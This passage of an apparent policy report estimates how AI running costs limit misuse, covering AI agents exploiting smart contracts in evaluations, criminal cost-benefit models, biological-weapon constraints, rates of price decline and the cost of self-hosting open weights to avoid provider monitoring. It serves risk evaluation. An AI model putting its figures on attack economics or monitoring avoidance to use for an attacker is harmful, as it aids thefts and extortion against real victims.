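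The $109 figure is very uncertain. With only two finds, the 95% confidence interval for the cost of finding a flaw runs from about $500 to $14,000. The figure also leaves out labour and assumes that the attacker exploits each flaw before anyone else does. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The other was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

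Xiao and colleagues regard their costs as a rough upper bound. Almost all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a criminal could save much of it by first screening out unpromising ones.

The value of thefts also varies widely. The same researchers tested models on older contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The models exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million in simulated funds, but two of them accounted for 92% of the value. The other 17 averaged about $22,000. A criminal might rationally pay for many searches that lose money in the hope of finding a flaw as valuable as those two, so an evaluator who looks only at the typical theft will underestimate what criminals would spend.

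Nor will a criminal always choose the cheapest model. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack every pool of money with the same flaw. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, provide a more recent comparison on 200 contracts that real attackers had already exploited:

| Model | Cost per contract | Cost for all 200 | Simulated takings |
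|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | $478 | $57.4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | $74 | $44.7 million |

DeepSeek's model took 78% as much money as the more expensive model, at about 15% of the cost. An attacker who chose it would save $404 but give up $12.7 million, so the price of the model is irrelevant when returns are this high.

These returns are weak evidence of real profits, because Huang and colleagues told the agents the flaw's type and which function contained it. The models may also have seen accounts of the attacks in their training data. In the December 2025 study, finding a flaw accounted for nearly all of the expense. Together, the two studies suggest that cost is mainly a barrier to finding flaws, and that exploiting a published flaw costs a few dollars.

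So far, criminals seem to have used AI less than one would expect from these figures. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), which draws on data from underground forums and other criminal sources, reports some early adoption in existing large-scale schemes for passive income and in simple click fraud, but no widespread disruption. Criminals have taken up "vibe coding", in which a model writes software from plain-language instructions, but only those who were already skilled use it effectively. A lower price alone would not have been enough for the others. The data predates the models that solved Zero Energy, and criminals may need less skill now.

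### One attack or thousands

Carlini and colleagues use a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack**

The last term is a fixed cost, which explains why criminals have usually had to either put great effort into one rich target, such as a bank, or build one crude attack and use it on millions of people. Tailoring an attack to each of a million victims would have taken too much human labour. A language model can do that tailoring, but the criminal has to pay to run it for every victim, which reduces the profit from each one.

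Carlini and colleagues measured this cost on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole set and found just over 300 passwords. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model would be worth using if a password sold for more than about 40 cents.

Reading one employee's mailbox with the model costs between 40 and 67 cents. That is negligible for a blackmailer interested in one executive, who could use the model at almost any price. Someone who has broken into a million similar mailboxes would have to spend $400,000 to $670,000, compared with $10,000 for the conventional tool, so they have to know that the average mailbox is worth more than the cost of reading it.

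A hypothetical comparison shows what happens as the price falls. One gang attacks 1,000 small firms and makes $3,000 from each, before paying for the model. Another attacks a single large company and makes $2 million:

| Cost per success | Profit from 1,000 small attacks | Profit from one large attack |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −$7 million | $1.99 million |
| $1,000 | $2 million | $1.999 million |
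| $100 | $2.9 million | $1.9999 million |

A cost of $10,000 prevents all 1,000 small attacks but has no effect on the large one. At $1,000, the small attacks become about as profitable as the large one, and there are many more small firms to attack. *Ransomware 3.0* predicts this kind of shift. A complete run of its prototype cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices, which would make it worthwhile to extort victims whom gangs now ignore.

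An estimate of the cost barrier should therefore specify how many successes the harm requires. If it requires thousands of cheap successes, the barrier can last until the price falls below the average return, but if it requires only one, the barrier ends as soon as a single actor can raise the money. The consequences of failure also differ. A gang that fails against 10% of its victims loses about 10% of its income, but an ideological group that fails once may be arrested, so it may be willing to pay extra for a more reliable model.

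Extremists also do work that depends on volume, mainly propaganda. Cheap text, images and translations reduce its cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the overall effect of extremists' use of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### Ways of avoiding the price

Some misusers won't pay the list price. They may use a stolen account, collect free credits meant for new customers, or buy a flat-rate subscription and use it as heavily as its limits allow. In each case the computation costs the same, but someone else pays for some or all of it.

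Flat-rate subscriptions are the simplest, since they are an ordinary product. In April 2026, Zhang found individual Claude plans at $20 and $100 a month. Subscribers pay nothing extra per task until they reach the plan's usage limit. If, hypothetically, a $100 plan allowed $1,000 worth of tokens a month, a $10,000 task would cost one subscriber $1,000 and take ten months. Using ten accounts would be faster but would make the activity easier for the provider to notice.

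Free credits come in small amounts, so they could cover a $100 task more easily than a $10,000 one. A stolen account may have a much higher spending limit, but a large bill is likely to alert the owner or the provider, who could cut off access in the middle of a job. None of these methods is likely to supply $1 million of computing. They matter most when a task costs a few times more than the actor could pay.

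Nobody knows how large these discounts are in practice, but an evaluator can calculate the discount that would remove the barrier. Someone with $300 would need 70% off a $1,000 cost, which a subscription might well provide, or 97% off a $10,000 cost. A release decision shouldn't rely much on a barrier that a modest discount would remove. Avoiding payment doesn't remove a closed model's safeguards, however, and these may still block the work.

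An actor can also wait for the price to fall. Zhang reports that among American terrorism cases with usable dates, about one in five took ten days or less to plan, and 98% were over within three years. Attackers who plan for only a few days must pay the current price, but a group that plans for a year or two can put off the expensive part until it is cheaper.

### Biology

Running costs offer much less protection against biological weapons, because most of the help a model gives is advice, and advice takes few tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each cost $50. Even ten million output tokens of long reasoning would cost only $500. An individual could afford that, and an ideological group could afford it easily.

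Good advice was also widely available by 2025. In August of that year, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for laboratory work with pathogens. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. A test of written answers can't show whether a novice who followed them would succeed in a laboratory, but it shows that the price of tokens was not the barrier.

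The physical work costs far more than running the model. In Zhang's tiers, renting space in a shared commercial laboratory costs $1,000 to $50,000, building a pathology laboratory costs $50,000 to $1 million, and building a mobile high-containment laboratory costs $1 million to $10 million. If a project costs $50,000 in total, a $500 model bill is 1% of that, and making the model ten times cheaper would reduce the total by less than 1%.

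Money doesn't buy everything the group needs, either. According to research that Zhang cites, tacit knowledge is a binding constraint on weapons programmes. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that AI can help plan a terrorist attack but that major barriers to carrying it out remain. It compares AI with war zones, where fighters learn from one another how to use a technology under real conditions. Mexican cartels went from 5 drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022 through the spread of human skill, not knowledge from AI.

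The disagreement is about how long skill will remain an obstacle. Chan thinks AI tools can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons at an expert level, and could also help them overcome a key bottleneck, spreading the pathogen. Qi Haotian replies that biological design tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, access to materials across borders and practical knowledge shared online. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. If models do replace practical skill, running costs are unlikely to become the barrier instead.

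Running costs could still limit access if one step of a project needed very long reasoning. Ord's multiplier implies a cost of $5,000 per answer, so a hundred answers would cost $500,000, more than nearly any terrorist plot in Zhang's data. But AISI found that performance on healthcare questions levelled off within an ordinary budget, so evaluators shouldn't assume such a step exists unless they have measured it.

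### Falling costs and enforcement

The comparisons so far use a single price. Sytsma's RAND framework describes how a whole system of controls is affected as the cost of a capability falls. More actors find the capability worth having, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number whose access the authorities will tolerate. The authorities have to stop everyone in that gap, so their work grows.

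Suppose that 20 untrustworthy actors would pay $1 million for a capability, 500 would pay $10,000 and 50,000 would pay $100, and that the authorities can investigate 1,000 actors a year. If the price falls a hundredfold, from $1 million to $10,000, they can still investigate everyone willing to pay it. If it falls another hundredfold, to $100, they can investigate only one in fifty. A control system that has worked for years may therefore fail suddenly, and its past success is poor evidence that it will survive the next fall in price.

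Sytsma finds that controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The structure of the model suggests that these conditions may be that acquisition costs keep falling, demand exceeds the access that authorities will tolerate, and the burden of enforcement outgrows what they can sustain. If so, policy can do little about the first in the long run, but it can affect the second by making wider access safe to tolerate and the third by making enforcement cheaper. Falling costs alone would then not defeat the controls.

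If export controls or rules on cloud access raised the cost slightly, the smart-contract attacker with a 6% margin would give up, while a gang expecting a $2 million ransom would pay the difference. Sytsma recommends extending the delay these measures create by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Investigating suspects one by one costs 100 times as much when there are 100 times as many suspects, but a check built into a service they all have to use might cost only a little more.

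Sytsma would use the time gained to work on safeguards at the later steps between capability and harm, especially on the inputs needed to cause damage, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. The clearest examples are in biology, where Michael O'Hanlon, also replying to Chan, points to screening people who want to use advanced tools for synthesising DNA and other nucleic acids. This screening would work equally well however much the buyer had paid for AI advice.

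## Choosing a rate of price decline from the historical record

To work out when a $10,000 attack will cost $100, an evaluator needs to know how fast the price of a fixed capability falls. Published estimates run from about 3-fold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers measured different things. For a long task with many steps, the evidence best supports a fall of about 5-fold a year, but anything from 3-fold to 30-fold is plausible.

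### From a benchmark score to a rate

The usual method has three steps. Researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit an exponential curve to the prices. In March 2025, Epoch AI did this for several scores on each of six benchmarks. One of its series starts from the original GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

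| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

An exponential fall is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the curve comes from a simple regression:

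**log(price) = a − b × time**

The line fitted to these six points falls 40-fold a year. Between the first and last points, the actual price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at 8 cents, below Phi 4's.

The price fell 46-fold in under eleven weeks in the spring of 2024 and then barely moved for seven months, so neither rate describes what a buyer would have seen. Any annual rate averages over steps like these, which makes it a poor guide to the price two or three months ahead.

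Researchers state the rate as a factor per year, a percentage per year or a halving time. If the price falls F-fold a year, then:

**percentage fall per year = 100 × (1 − 1/F)**

**halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log F**

For example, a price that falls 71% a year is at 29% of its starting level after twelve months. That is a 3.45-fold fall (1 ÷ 0.29), and the price halves every 6.7 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 3.45).

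| Fall per year | As a percentage | Halving time | What $10,000 becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 7.6 months | $3,333 |
| 5-fold | 80% | 5.2 months | $2,000 |
| 10-fold | 90% | 3.6 months | $1,000 |
| 30-fold | 97% | 2.4 months | $333 |
| 64-fold | 98.4% | 2.0 months | $156 |
| 900-fold | 99.9% | 1.2 months | $11 |

After one year, a 90% annual decline leaves the price about three times as high as a 97% decline would, even though the two rates sound similar.

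### Estimates at a fixed score

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The slower declines include those for old, easy thresholds, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The 900-fold figure appears to come from GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, where the trend line is based on four models released within seven months. The price of that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 63-fold, and would have fallen 900-fold only if the same pace had lasted a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not persist.

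These are prices per token, but a misuser pays for the whole task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged for that model. Their prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages and run from April 2024 to November 2025. They regressed the logarithm of the cost on both the date and the score, so they could include models at every level instead of fixing one score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

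| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified most resembles a cyberattack, because the model has to work through a real code base in many steps. But it has the least data, with 13 points. The range of estimates includes factors below 1, which would mean that the price rose, so the data can't rule out that software work of a given quality got no cheaper.

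When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, not just those that were good value, the three rates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. The earlier, higher rates are closer to what a misuser who looks for the best value faces.

*Cost-of-Pass* tracked the cost per success itself. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold a year on another, AIME 2024. The subject and method were the same, so the choice of problems alone can change the rate almost eightfold.

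Prices have fallen much faster on some coding benchmarks. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and gets five tries to improve it. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is a 64-fold fall per year. Three standard ways of fitting a line to the same data give halving times of 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 months, so the estimated annual fall ranges from 33-fold to about 145-fold. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with about a year of data, gives a wider range of halving times, from 1.0 to 2.4 months.

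For harder mathematics, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, equivalent to 5-fold a year. The essay puts the general trend at "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

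### Prices fall when new models arrive

The most recent price record comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used its data from February 2024 to October 2026 to build a hedonic index, which economists use to measure price changes with quality held constant. They regressed the price of a token on the model's capability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. The index tracks the change in price that these features don't explain. It fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold.

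They also followed the prices of the same models from week to week. Those prices fell by 14% a year on a simple average but rose by about 11% a year when weighted by usage, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. In a typical week, fewer than one model in 25 changed its list price. Almost all of the fall in the price of capability therefore came from new models.

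An evaluator who extrapolates a model's own price history will usually predict no fall in price. It is more useful to estimate when a cheaper model will be able to do the same task. To get the lower price, a misuser has to switch to that model, which may mean adapting the agent software and getting around different safeguards.

Posted prices also fall slowly when researchers group models by market position. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts 62 prices recorded since 2020 into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (1.9-fold a year) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (1.6-fold a year), while flagship models showed no usable trend. Because Du defined the tiers by price, a model that becomes cheap enough leaves its tier, which flattens the trend. The result is evidence that developers keep charging high prices for their best models, but it is a poor guide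 to how soon last year's best performance becomes cheap.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

The causes of the fall matter because some can continue for longer than others. Gundlach and colleagues separated them by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should reflect technical progress. They divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware to get the part due to algorithms. They attributed the extra fall among closed models to competition. Applying the same division to their overall rates gives:

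| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" covers every technical improvement except those in chips, including better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token. Algorithms contribute about the same amount to the price decline on both benchmarks, and most of the difference between the benchmarks comes from competition.

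Gundlach and colleagues' hardware figure may be slightly too high. The study they rely on found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but they treat this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic figure from 3.2 to about 3.5 and leave the total unchanged.

Du attributes almost none of the price decline to hardware, but newer figures suggest that hardware does contribute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, through some mixture of better-suited chips and better software for running models.

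*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) checks the algorithmic part of the price decline against other evidence. The 3.2-fold estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and depends on a small group of open models over a short period. Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the rest among three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Multiplying by 1.3 for hardware gives about 3.3-fold a year, close to the hedonic index.

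Tadepalli also explains why raw prices have fallen faster than this. Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. Cutting the computation per answer tenfold multiplies training costs by roughly 10 to 100. That is worthwhile for a model with millions of customers, but a developer has little reason to do it for a skill that few customers want. If a harmful task needs such a skill, the price of the task may fall more slowly than benchmark prices have.

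Competition is the least predictable of the three. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than OpenAI charged for o1. Margins can also rise. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that Anthropic's margin was 40% in 2025 and is probably above 80% on Fable in 2026. A dollar's worth of computing sells for $1.67 at a 40% margin and $5 at an 80% margin, so that change would triple the price to customers and cancel out about a year of algorithmic progress.

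High margins may last for a while, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But a price war could end them within weeks, and the price of a harmful task would then fall threefold without any technical advance. Someone running stolen or open weights on their own chips pays no developer's margin, so the better guide to their costs is the open-weight trend, in which prices fell 4.6-fold a year on science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics.

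### Why the estimates disagree

In common units, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | Up to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | Cost per task at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 33-fold to 145-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at equal scores | 2024–2025 | 5-fold to 12-fold |
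| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost at equal capability | Mainly 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token, adjusted for quality | 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold |

Token prices can overstate or understate the fall in the cost of a task. When reasoning models arrived, they used many more tokens than their predecessors, so the cost of a task fell more slowly than the price of a token. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their rates of decline are lower than Epoch AI's. On FrontierMath, the task got cheaper even though each token cost about three times as much. The hedonic index measures only token prices, so if recent models need fewer tokens, it understates the fall in the cost of a task.

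The choice of threshold matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a high score is often large, inefficient and sold at a premium, so later models can match it at a much lower price. The smallest models on the market may already reach a low score, which leaves less room for its price to fall. A new dangerous capability is at the top of the range, so its price will probably fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

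The measured rate of decline also depends on when the first model to reach a given score is released. If a developer releases an expensive model on Monday and a cheap one with the same score on Tuesday, the record shows an enormous fall in price in one day, but if both come out on Tuesday, it shows none. The WeirdML figures have this problem because they measure each cost against the first model to reach the score, though monthly sampling reduces the effect.

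Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in 2023, before their data begin. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since the fastest falls Epoch AI found came in the last year of its data, which overlaps with the Gundlach data.

Finally, some of the measured fall in prices may not be real, because developers train new models towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and describes its own 2025 study as probably "unusually vulnerable" to this problem. WeirdML is some evidence against the worry, because its prices fell very fast even though few developers are likely to have trained for such odd tasks.

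A cheap model can match an expensive one on most work and still do much worse on a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship model the company had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two using OpenAI's published results. Luna scored higher on 7 of 10 benchmarks of agentic and professional work, but on a test of recalling details from very long texts, it scored 41%, while GPT-5.5 scored 82%. An attack that runs for many hours may depend on this ability, since the agent has to keep track of what it has already found, so the price of such an attack may not have fallen.

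### Rising costs at the frontier

The newest capabilities get more expensive even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The evidence is limited because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, but the direction is clear. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get a record score from o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

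Computation can get cheaper while record scores get more expensive. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next record needs a hundred times more of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, spending mattered much less, possibly because developers had improved those skills through extra training, which doesn't directly raise running costs.

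In a hypothetical case, a new dangerous capability appears each year, each costs five times as much at first as the one before, and every price then falls 5-fold a year:

| Capability | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| B | Not available | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| C | Not available | Not available | $25,000 |

Someone with $1,000 can afford A at once, B after a year and C after two. No single capability stays out of reach for long, but something is always too expensive for this person, which can make cost look like a lasting protection. Ord has argued that the growing use of inference creates a persistent economic burden. Epoch AI doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, even if it starts high.

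It is less certain that new capabilities will keep starting at higher prices relative to the work they do. Ord sees moderate evidence in METR's data that frontier models are becoming more expensive per hour of human work replaced. The estimate divides the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon, and the longest, most expensive tasks determine that budget. In the same data, successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon cost roughly 3% of what the human work would cost, and this share has not risen as models have improved. This suggests that bills are rising mainly because models can now finish longer tasks.

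If the 3% figure carried over to attacks, an attack that would take experts 1,000 hours at $100 an hour might at first cost about $3,000 to run. That estimate is probably too low, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that only governments will be able to afford a new capability at first.

### A rate for a long harmful task

No long price series exists for any harmful task, so the rate has to be based on the most similar legitimate work. Estimates put the annual price decline at 4.7-fold for software repairs and about 5-fold for hard mathematics. A central rate of 5-fold a year is therefore reasonable for a long cyberattack.

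For a slow case, 3-fold fits both the hedonic index and Tadepalli's pooled estimate with hardware added. It assumes that algorithms and chips keep improving and that competition adds little. For a fast case, 30-fold is close to the top of the interval for software repairs, the rate for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and the slowest reading of the WeirdML data. Starting from $10,000, the three rates give:

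| Rate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 3-fold | $3,333 | $1,111 |
| Central, 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 |
| Fast, 30-fold | $333 | $11 |

The projected prices in the slow and fast cases differ by a factor of ten after one year and a hundred after two. Beyond that, we can project little except that the price will be much lower. Even the slow case may be too fast for some tasks, because the software data are consistent with no decline at all.

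The estimated rate of price decline should be above 5-fold for the first year if a single, very expensive model has only just reached the capability, or if the capability relies on ordinary programming skill, which developers compete to sell cheaply. The rate should be lower for tasks that need reliable memory over many hours or knowledge that few paying customers want, because cheap models may match the flagship model's benchmark scores long before they can do those tasks.

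AISI's Zero Energy results are one direct check on these rates. The median cost of taking over that network fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. A 2.6-fold fall would take seven months at the central rate and more than three at the fast one. Two models from one developer, tested on one network, are too little evidence to justify a new rate, and prices usually fall in steps, so this may have been one of them. But a second fall of that size within a few months would be a good reason to use the fast case for cyberattacks.

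An evaluator can get better evidence by running the same harmful task on each promising new model, especially the cheap ones, and recording the cost per success. After four or five releases, that record will be more informative than any benchmark because it tracks the cost of the task itself. Until then, the estimate should give all three rates. If the barrier ending sooner than expected would harm people, the fast rate deserves the most attention, even though it is less likely than the central one.

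## Allowing for cheaper hardware and quantization

The projected falls of 3-fold to 30-fold a year are based mainly on what providers charge. Someone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring has to run open or stolen weights on their own machines or on rented ones. They face an outlay before the model produces a single token, and then a running cost for every token after that:

**private cost per success = (outlay ÷ number of successes) + running cost per success**

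A $2,500 graphics card adds $2,500 to the cost of a single success, but only $25 per success when spread over a hundred. Hardware for the largest models costs far more, and most of that money goes on memory.

### Memory and the outlay

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The amount of memory depends on the number of parameters and how many bits store each one:

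**bytes of memory = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, and 141 for its successor, the H200. For the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, the formula gives:

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
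| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 terabytes | 7 |

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the model, the developer trained K3 to use 4-bit weights and released it in that form. K3's memory requirement therefore already includes the fourfold reduction that an evaluator would predict by starting at the top of this table. Evaluators should always check the precision of the published weights before allowing for quantization.

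Ten chips would not quite be enough. SemiAnalysis notes that K3 stores its weights in groups of 32, and each group needs a shared scaling factor. If that factor takes 8 bits, as is usual for this format, the weights average 4.25 bits each and take up about 1.49 terabytes, which requires eleven chips. The chips also need working memory for the text they are processing. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 30% more than its weights alone. With the same margin, K3 would need 14 H200s or about 24 H100s.

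An H100 cost between $25,000 and $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), so 24 would cost $600,000 to $840,000, not counting servers. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run K3 efficiently, which would cost $1.6 million to $2.2 million at those prices. That is too much for individuals and most terrorist groups, but not for many companies or the largest ransomware gangs.

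But a misuser can rent the chips. Spheron, which rents out chips itself, found H100s for $2.20 to $12.29 an hour, so 24 of them would cost about $53 an hour at the lowest price. At that price, buying a chip pays off only after 16 to 22 months of continuous use, even without counting servers and electricity, so anyone planning a single operation would rent. The company that owns the machines can ask who the customer is, but it wouldn't ordinarily see what the model writes.

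### Total and active parameters

K3 uses only its "active" parameters for each token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts these at 104 billion, under 4% of the total. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and it selects 16 of 896 for each token.

The amount of computation per token depends on the active parameters, but the memory depends on the total, because the next token may need different experts. A comparison by the blog Intelligibberish (2026) shows the effect on a smaller scale. It gives rough speeds for two of Alibaba's Qwen models at 4 bits on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming:

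| Model | Memory for the weights | Active parameters | Tokens per second | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.5 gigabytes | 27 billion | 30–40 | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 17.5 gigabytes | 3 billion | 100–120 | 73.4% |

The mixture-of-experts model needs 30% more memory and scores slightly lower, but it generates text about three times as fast. Designs like this reduce the cost of each token but increase the upfront hardware cost. They suit a provider, which can spread that upfront cost over millions of customers, much better than someone running the model alone.

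### Why providers pay less per token

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. When it serves one user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. If the chip handles many requests in a batch, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. A chip therefore produces the most tokens when it serves many clients at once, as Tom's Hardware explains.

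Suppose that someone rents 24 H100s for $52.80 an hour to run a model of K3's size, and that each request slows down somewhat as the batch grows. The speeds here are hypothetical:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per hour in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 180,000 | $293 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.6 million | $33 |
| 100 | 25 | 9 million | $5.90 |

Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so the lone user in this example pays about 20 times the provider's price. At any moment, that user needs 16 of the 896 experts in a layer but also pays to keep the other 880 in memory. A provider handling thousands of requests at once can use nearly all the experts.

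Batching also takes spare memory, since each request needs its own working space. Wing VC cites a late-2024 benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B in which eight of AMD's MI300X chips produced about 1,970 tokens per second, while eight H100s, with no memory left for batching, produced 643. A private user who rents only the minimum memory needed to run a model would also have none left for batching.

The effect on the price of an attack depends on how many attacks there are. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, at a cost of $429. If an open-weight model of K3's size could do the same work in the same time, renting 24 H100s for it would cost about $2,250. The renter also pays while the agent waits for a scan or a download to finish. An individual with a few hundred dollars couldn't afford this, but a criminal group could.

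The same machines could work on ten targets at once, which would cut the cost to about $250 per attempt at the speeds in the table. Running a model privately is therefore expensive mainly for someone who wants one result, because a gang with many victims gets much of the provider's cost advantage.

### How quantization works

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16. To convert one to the other, a simple form of quantization goes through these steps:

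1. Divide the weights into small groups.
2. Find the largest weight in each group, ignoring its sign, and choose a scaling factor that brings it to the top of the available range.
3. Divide every weight in the group by that factor and round the result to the nearest available level.
4. Store the rounded codes and the scaling factor.
5. When the model runs, multiply the codes by the factor to get back approximate weights.

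For example, a group of four weights (0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04) might be stored using whole-number levels from −7 to 7. The scaling factor is 0.1, the codes are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the recovered weights are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the factor would have to be 1, and the original four weights would come back as 1, 0, 0 and 0, losing almost all of their detail.

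Small groups limit the damage that one unusually large weight can do, but they need more scaling factors, which take up memory. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a free, downloadable compressed version of K3, uses large groups of 512 weights for most of the layers it compresses. It compensates by fitting the spacing of the levels to each group.

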